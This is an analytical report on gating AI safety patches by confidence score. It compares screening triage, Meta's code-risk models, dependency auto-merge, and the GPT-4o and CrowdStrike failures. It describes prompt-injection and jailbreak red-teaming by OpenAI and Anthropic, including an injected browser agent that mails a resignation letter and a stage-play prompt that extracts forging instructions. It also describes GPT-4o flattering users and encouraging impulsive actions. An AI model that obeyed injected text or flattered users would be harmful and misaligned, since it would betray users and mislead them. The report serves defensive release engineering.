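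The radiologists also used the AI to help spot cancers, so the trial tested routing and assistance together. The assistance may have made up for the loss of the second reader. A third group, with two readers and AI assistance for every scan, would have separated the effects. AJMC (2026) adds that the trial covered one country and one screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. Wrong advice misled inexperienced readers most in the mammogram experiment described earlier.

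### Scans that nobody reads

Deploying a patch automatically is more like leaving a scan unread than having one person read it. Much of the evidence on unread scans comes from old records, which let researchers check which cancers a cut-off would have missed without putting anyone at risk.

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer. Leaving scans with a score of 5 or less unread would have reduced the reading by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers. A cut-off of 2 would have reduced the reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers. These estimates are based on radiologists reading the remaining scans as before, but removing the easy cases could change how they read.

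A quarter of those examinations showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. If the same percentages applied to 100,000 women with 500 detectable cancers, a cut-off of 5 would leave 47,000 scans unread and miss 35 cancers, or 7% of the total. Fewer than one in 1,000 unread scans would contain a cancer, so that rate alone would make the cut-off look safer than it is. When bad patches are rare, a low error rate can mislead a developer in the same way, as with the earlier gate that met its 95% guarantee while deploying every bad patch.

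A Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues was more encouraging. According to *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, it used records from 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 without. It found that AI alone could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected, possibly halving the workload. The two studies used different scans, and a cut-off that is safe in one collection may not be safe in another.

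Small studies can also miss the problem. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) had a more realistic sample of 9,581 examinations, but screening found cancer in only 68 of them. Even if a cut-off missed none of those 68, its true miss rate could be as high as 4%.

The rule used in MASAI would be dangerous if nobody read the scans that scored 1 to 9. In the comparison of software versions, the version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The other 12.9% would have gone unread. A newer version raised the share scoring 10 to 93.5%, which would roughly halve the number missed, but another update could make the same cut-off less safe.

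In another retrospective study, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to clinicians. They trained it on past cases, using the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. CoDoC finds the ranges of scores in which the AI has been more reliable than the clinicians, which lets it apply learning to defer without retraining the AI. On British breast-screening records, it would have reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. On tuberculosis scans, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems. The clinicians had made their decisions before CoDoC existed, so the study can't show how they would behave with a different mix of cases.

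### Holding back risky code

Meta uses a diff risk score to predict whether a code change (a "diff") will cause a serious production incident. It introduced the scores to relax its code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it restricts changes to avoid failures. Previously, experts had listed the parts of the code that seemed riskiest. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, tested the experts' list on past changes. It would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, not much better than choosing at random. A statistical model that held back the same share of changes would have caught 60.8% of incidents.

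Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, fine-tuned a language model to predict incidents. They trained it on changes up to May 2023 and tested it on 181,052 changes from July to October, which caused 305 incidents. The labels were unusually reliable because experts at Meta investigate each incident to find its cause. The table shows what the model would have caught. Its last two columns are calculated from the reported percentages.

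| Riskiest share held back | Incidents caught | Incidents from released changes | Released changes per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 305 | 594 |
| 5% | 26.2% | 225 | 764 |
| 10% | 42.3% | 176 | 926 |
| 50% | 88.5% | 35 | 2,586 |

The model did about as well on changes from a second part of the company, where it caught 88.8% of incidents at the 50% level. But almost all the changes it would hold back are harmless. At the 10% level, only 129 of the roughly 18,100 changes held back would have caused an incident. Holding back so many harmless changes is tolerable during a freeze because most of them can wait a few days, but a patch against an attack already in use can't wait that long.

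To help the model learn from rare incidents, Abreu and colleagues trained it on a sample in which one change in six caused an incident, compared with about one in 600 in the test data. Its raw scores therefore probably overstate the risk, but they still rank the changes, which is enough for a gate that holds back a fixed percentage of them. A patch gate could also set its threshold as a percentile.

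Meta's results in production were good, but there was no control group. During the winter 2023 freeze, the company held back 16% of changes, though engineers could still release some of those by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, Meta released 42% more changes and had 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per change fell by about two-thirds. Other improvements to testing or code during the year could explain part of the fall. Meta says in *The state of the research* (2025) that it released more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period in 2024 with "minimal production impact", but gives no incident count. At the average rate in the test data, 10,000 changes would cause about 17 incidents.

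Mockus and colleagues also found that changes with more reviewers and better test coverage had a higher predicted risk. Engineers may have checked those changes more carefully because they already suspected them, which is likelier than reviews causing incidents. A score trained on past patches could likewise penalise patches for having been reviewed.

Amazon's Prime Video also wants to release safe changes during live events. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), its model caught 78.8% of risky changes in held-out data from 2024, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. About 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents. If the model performed equally well at that rate, about 1.1% of the changes it released would still cause incidents. Prime Video had planned but not yet run a trial during live events, in which the model would score changes without controlling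 their release.

### Code that merges without review

Changes released during a freeze have usually been through ordinary code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which lets some changes skip human review. RADAR is the closest system in this section to a patch gate.

An AI-written change must come from an approved source and avoid restricted code, such as code subject to financial-reporting rules. Its risk score must be among the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if its source has a good safety record. An AI reviewer must then find no sign of risk and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. For changes from Meta's main AI coding tool, the source is the set of instructions that produced them, and each set needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals or rejections. Each set also has a daily limit on released changes,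 and people have a short time to reject a change before it takes effect.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Changes it reviewed had one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them one-third as often. These figures show that RADAR handles a very safe group of changes, but not that skipping review is harmless, because the score selects safe changes to begin with. In the 2023 test, the riskier half of changes caused 270 incidents and the safer half only 35, although both had presumably gone through Meta's usual review. The rates also cover all reviewed changes, including those RADAR didn't release.

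Meta relaxed one risk threshold to include the safest 50% of changes instead of the safest 25%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer. But they report incident rates only for the whole period, so an increase after the threshold changed might not show in the average. They acknowledge that their comparisons don't establish causation.

Randomly assigning eligible changes to human review or automatic release would measure how skipping review affects the number of incidents. If Meta had done this with the 331,720 released changes, and they had caused incidents at the same rate as the safer half of changes in 2023, each group would have had about 64 incidents, which is enough to detect a large increase in incidents but not a small one.

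The existing review may have added little protection for these changes. Adams and colleagues report that experts examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean ordinary review wouldn't have stopped them. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that before the company automated approvals, people approved over half of the changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

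### Automatic updates to outside libraries

Most software depends on libraries that other people maintain, and tools such as GitHub's Dependabot propose an update when a new version appears. Dependabot can show a compatibility score, the percentage of other projects whose automatic checks passed with the same update.

Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, examined 618,045 Dependabot compatibility scores. For 83% of updates, fewer than five projects had tried the update, so Dependabot showed no score. About three-quarters of the scores it could show were above 90%, which makes it hard to tell safe updates from risky ones. Even a score of 100% from five projects is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

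Passing the checks doesn't prove that an update is safe either. Only 17% of the checks were specifically tests, although some others included tests as part of a larger process. In a study that Rombaut and colleagues cite, Hejderup and Gousios planted faults in libraries and found that projects' tests detected 47% of the faults in libraries they used directly and 35% in those they used indirectly. A score based on such tests can be high simply because every project's tests miss the same fault.

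Some respondents to a survey in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) wanted updates to merge automatically when the tests passed. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that third-party automation merged 8.17% of Dependabot's proposed updates. There is little evidence on how often automatically merged updates later caused incidents.

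Organisations usually automate only the smaller updates. *Dependency auto merge policy*, from Britain's Office of the Public Guardian, lets minor updates merge without review if they pass the tests and are at least three days old, but requires a person to approve major ones. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* has allowed automatic minor updates by default since August 2026, but advises teams to base their level of automation on how much they trust their own tests. Mend's *Config your repository scan to use Smart Merge* describes a confidence rating that combines test results, the update's age and the number of projects that have adopted it.

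The waiting period matters because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions of popular libraries. Such a version can pass every test, but a few days' delay gives somebody time to discover it.

### Comparison with safety patches

The table compares the two settings that have outcome data with safety patches.

| | Breast screening | Code changes at Meta | Safety patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled outcomes | About 175 interval cancers among 105,915 women in MASAI | 1,981 incidents among 855,282 training changes | 15 threats a quarter at Sangfor |
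| Stability of cases | Cancers change little, but scoring software is updated | Code changes gradually | Attacks, judges and main models can all change within months |
| Adversary | None | Rare, since most authors want their code to work | Attackers look for what a patch misses |
| Speed of feedback | Up to two years, but most missed cancers cause symptoms | Usually fast, through monitoring | Fast for some attacks, but some over-refusal may never come to light |
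| Reversibility | Treatment may start too late | Engineers can often undo a change quickly | Easy for filter rules and harder for fine-tuned models, but harmful answers can't be recalled |

The biggest obstacle to applying Meta's method to whole patches is the shortage of labelled outcomes. Meta trained its model on nearly 2,000 incidents, while at Sangfor's pace even checking a threshold would take years. RADAR requires a 60-day safety record, which would cover only about ten patches from all sources combined. A developer could still train a score on more plentiful events, such as judge errors or blocked customer messages, but it would predict only part of a patch's quality.

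The low failure rates also don't carry over to AI safety patches, because they depend on nobody deliberately exploiting weaknesses in the gate. Tumours don't change in response to a cut-off, and the safer half of Meta's changes caused only 11.5% of incidents because few authors were trying to get harmful code into it. An attacker who learned which kinds of patch a pipeline deploys without review could concentrate on provoking those.

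Feedback on patches is least reliable for over-refusal. A pharmacy customer who is refused an answer about a "script" may go elsewhere without reporting the refusal, so patch developers have to look for these failures by auditing deployed patches or replaying old traffic. MASAI could count missed cancers even among the scans that caused no concern, because a woman whose cancer was missed will usually return to a doctor.

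RADAR's daily limits and delay before release are easier to copy because neither needs a long record of outcomes. Another useful rule, from the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, let authors clear a high-risk warning on a change by adding a way to switch it off safely. For patches, this would favour filter rules that operators can disable one at a time.

MASAI's routing rule could also work for a developer who normally has two people approve each patch. One person would review each high-scoring patch, and two would review each of the rest. If 800 of 1,000 patches scored high, reviews would fall from 2,000 to 1,200. This would save much less work than automatic deployment, but every patch would still get a human verdict that the developer could compare with its score.

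## What AI developers disclose, and updates that failed after passing their checks

Meta has published incident rates for code changes that skip human review, but AI developers don't appear to have published anything comparable for safety patches. They report how well their automated attackers work and how much harder their models have become to attack, but say much less about how they decide to release a fix.

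### Find-and-fix loops

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of attacking and retraining a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections that the agent follows. In one demonstration, the agent sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead of writing an out-of-office reply. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. OpenAI also uses the findings to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context.

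By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model retrained in this way. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the release, whether a small group of users received the model first, or what test score the model needed. It also gives no figure for how often the new model refuses or abandons legitimate tasks.

OpenAI also reports results for GPT-Red, the automated attacker it used to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios not used in its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were new, but GPT-5.6 had been trained against the same attacker, so this is weaker evidence about attackers that work differently.

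OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and lost capabilities and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it gives no figures. A test that is too small can miss a large loss, as happened in the experiments with automated researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's improved classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, so at most one request in 2,000 was refused by mistake. Without figures from OpenAI, readers can't calculate a similar limit for GPT-5.6.

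*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a related method. Google continuously tests past, current and future versions of Gemini with attacks that adapt to the model's defences, and uses the successful attacks to train later versions. Google presents this as a way to test and strengthen models, not as a rule for deciding which fixes can skip human review.

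Anthropic's equivalent is Anvil, which Skye and Eam describe as using Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported in October that Anvil needed at most 48 hours for those tests, and that Anthropic brought forward a goal it had set for January 2027. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), explains that the 24 tests paired each of eight biosecurity questions with three generations of classifiers. In one earlier bounty programme, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

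Anthropic also used Anvil to compare successive versions of classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. When researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. When Anvil could adapt its attacks, it still broke through but needed about three times as many requests. In live traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1.

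The replay test therefore showed a 99% improvement, while live traffic on Opus 5 showed 56%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic made other improvements at the same time, but it suggests that a gate relying on replayed attacks could assign far too much confidence to a patch.

Anvil's tests also show why people still need to check what counts as a successful attack. 智东西 reports that outside experts claimed success in 11 of the 22 combinations of cybersecurity task and model they tried. Anthropic examined the logs and found that nine of the 11 successes claimed had relied on a helper model with weak safeguards or none. Those nine didn't meet Anthropic's definition because the protected model had not carried out the whole attack.

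Uber gives the most detailed account of a release process. Its guard model checks messages to and from customer-facing agents against lists of what each agent should and shouldn't do. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, explain how Uber updates these lists:

1. Software groups the guard model's mistakes and drafts a change. It can't alter the labels, approve its own draft or edit the live lists.
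2. The draft must meet thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. The tests use clear-cut examples, difficult attacks and real traffic, all kept separate from the examples that prompted the change.
3. An independent human reviewer must approve the draft, however well it scored.
4. The new version runs in shadow mode, where it judges a sample of live traffic without affecting users.
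5. It then takes effect for a limited share of traffic before going live everywhere. If it causes problems, Uber keeps or restores the previous version.

People therefore approve every change, not just the ambiguous ones. Automation reduces the work of finding and testing changes, and the thresholds screen out weak drafts before anyone reads them. Uber doesn't publish the threshold values.

The company reports that its guard model blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages in production and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should block. To estimate these rates, it has a stronger model classify the messages without access to the guard model's decisions. People check the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree. That sample can reveal mistakes that both models make, much as random audits do for patches. The company doesn't estimate the rates by counting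 disagreements between the guard model's old and new versions, because either version could be wrong.

Pal and colleagues also tested adding a list of forbidden requests to a list of allowed ones. On their benchmark, the share of bad messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. Many safety patches also add something to block, so a developer needs to know both rates to judge whether a patch is worthwhile.

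None of these companies appears to publish a confidence threshold above which a safety patch deploys without review. Anthropic's self-assessment gives conversations a priority score, but Zhang and colleagues use it to choose which conversations people review, not to approve patches. The closest published rules are Sangfor's F1 threshold for its guard model and Meta's requirement of 8 out of 10 from an AI code reviewer, but neither score measures the probability that a safety patch is good.

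Developers may have good reason to keep a confidence threshold secret, since attackers could use it to provoke patches that would pass it. But they could keep the threshold secret and still publish how many automatically deployed patches later turned out to be bad. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether any developer routes patches by confidence, or how well it works.

### The GPT-4o update

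OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a general update rather than a safety patch, and people decided to release it. They had to decide how far to trust good test results, and the same question arises when a gate routes safety patches by confidence.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Testing each change separately couldn't reveal this combined effect. Testing filter rules one at a time can likewise miss the damage they do together.

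The finished model did well in automated evaluations. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

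The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had used the same kind of data as a reward when training the update. A model that has learned to earn good ratings by flattering people will tend to do well on a test that counts ratings. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

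The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company was trying to avoid new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days, although the new prompt made it less harmful toward the end.

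OpenAI says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could affect mental health. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model also endorsed harmful content. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people the model harmed.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural concerns even when the metrics look good. A patch gate could adopt the second policy by sending a patch to human review whenever a tester objects, whatever the patch's score. A score based only on automated tests would leave out testers' objections, which were the only signal that was right about GPT-4o.

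### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that runs deep inside Windows on customers' computers. To respond quickly to new attacks between full software releases, the company sends out small configuration files that specify the suspicious behaviour Falcon should look for. These files contain no program code and are a lot like filter rules for an AI system.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of rule introduced that February. The definition of the rule listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the 12 automated test cases, a stress test in March, and the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April all allowed any value for the last input, so Falcon never tried to read it.

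On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released two more rules for its Falcon security software, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. An automatic validator passed the file because it was built on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says the company relied on the March stress test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules. None of these had tested what would happen when Falcon needed the 21st input, so together they gave little more assurance than any one of them alone. Even without this gap, the four earlier successes would have been weak evidence, because four in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

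Running the new rules in Falcon itself before release could have revealed the fault, and releasing them in stages would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already staged its full software releases, sending them to its own computers first and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The configuration files had no such protection, even though a bad one could also crash a computer.

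CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so people had to fix them by hand. The company introduced automated repairs on July 22. About 97% of installations of the affected type were back online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the release.

The Hacker News (2024) reports that the update crippled millions of Windows devices, and Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected downtime at 759 American hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. Of those services, 631 were nonclinical or impossible to categorise. The study measured interruptions to internet-connected services, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

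The slow recovery also shows that a small configuration change isn't always easy to reverse. The pharmacy can switch off a filter rule on its own server in seconds, but if the rule ran on customers' phones and made the app crash at startup, the pharmacy might have no way to send the correction.

Neither case shows how often updates fail. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. If one of the five failed, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many configuration files it had released. Both cases also became public because their effects were obvious, so collecting such reports would miss many less obvious failures, such as a filter rule that turns away a few customers a day.

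### Staged release and rollback

After the crash, CrowdStrike introduced staged release for its configuration files. A new file now goes to a small group of computers first. If it causes no problems, it moves to a larger group, where software monitors crashes, false alarms and performance before the release expands further. If the software detects a problem, CrowdStrike restores the previous file. If the July update had gone to 1% of the affected computers first and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

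Staged release lowers the confidence that a gate needs because it reduces the expected loss from a bad patch. Let L be the loss if the patch goes straight to everyone, f the fraction of that loss that occurs during the first stage, and q the chance that the first stage reveals the problem. With staging, the expected loss from a bad patch is

fL + (1 − q)L.

The first term is the harm during the first stage, and the second is the expected harm after a wider release if nobody has noticed the problem. The table assumes that L equals the cost of 100 reviews, f is 1%, and reviewers are perfect and cause no delay.

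| Release method | Expected loss from a bad patch | Deploy automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to everyone | 100 | 0.99 |
| Staged, 90% chance of detection | 11 | 0.91 |
| Staged, 50% chance of detection | 51 | 0.98 |
| Staged, 10% chance of detection | 91 | 0.989 |

Detecting the problem reduces the expected loss much more than keeping the first stage small does. With a 50% chance of detection, halving f would reduce it only from 51 to 50.5. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would reduce the loss to 11. Even then, the pharmacy's patch, which scored 0.89, would go to a reviewer.

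Over-refusal is much harder to detect than a crash. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant normally blocks 1% of messages, and the "script" rule raises this to 1.2%. If the first stage covers 5% of the 20,000 daily messages, the rule will wrongly block about two messages a day. An automatic comparison of blocking rates would need roughly 20,000 messages under the new rule, or about three weeks of first-stage traffic, to detect the increase reliably.

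Shadow mode could reveal this problem sooner. As with replayed traffic, someone would read the messages the rule would have blocked, and no customer would lose an answer. Shadow mode works less well for a fine-tuned model, because users never see the model's answers and so can't react to them.

Staged release is also likely to miss rare harms. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, and the developer handles a million conversations a day. If the first stage covers 1% of conversations, there is about a 10% chance that it produces any dangerous advice on its first day, and somebody would still have to notice it. After full release, the model would give dangerous advice in about ten conversations a day.

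The GPT-4o update shows that a trial on a small group can miss even a common problem. In its A/B test, OpenAI gave real users the flattering model but counted their approval as a success. A longer test that measured success the same way might only have made the company more confident in the update.

A weakened defence is harder still to detect if nobody has attacked it yet. Fine-tuning a model to resist one attack might make it more vulnerable to another, but ordinary traffic won't reveal the new vulnerability. Monitoring results could even improve, because a weaker defence may refuse fewer legitimate requests. Developers therefore need to attack the new version themselves before releasing it widely.

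智东西 describes a library of 79 Anvil sessions that cut the time needed to evaluate a classifier from about a day to three hours while still ranking the versions correctly. Because each session starts from a strategy that has worked before, the library may miss an unfamiliar weakness, so a developer would also need to let the attacker search freely from time to time.

Releasing a patch in stages gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw they are already using. If forty people a day use the stage-play prompt and the first stage covers 5% of users for two days, the assistant would give out about 76 more sets of forging instructions. Some of the people it turned away might also succeed from another account.

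Rolling back a safety patch can bring back the flaw it was meant to fix. A developer should therefore have a temporary defence ready, much as OpenAI used a new system prompt while it restored the old GPT-4o. If the pharmacy had to withdraw its "script" rule, it could block the exact stage-play prompt while someone wrote a better rule.
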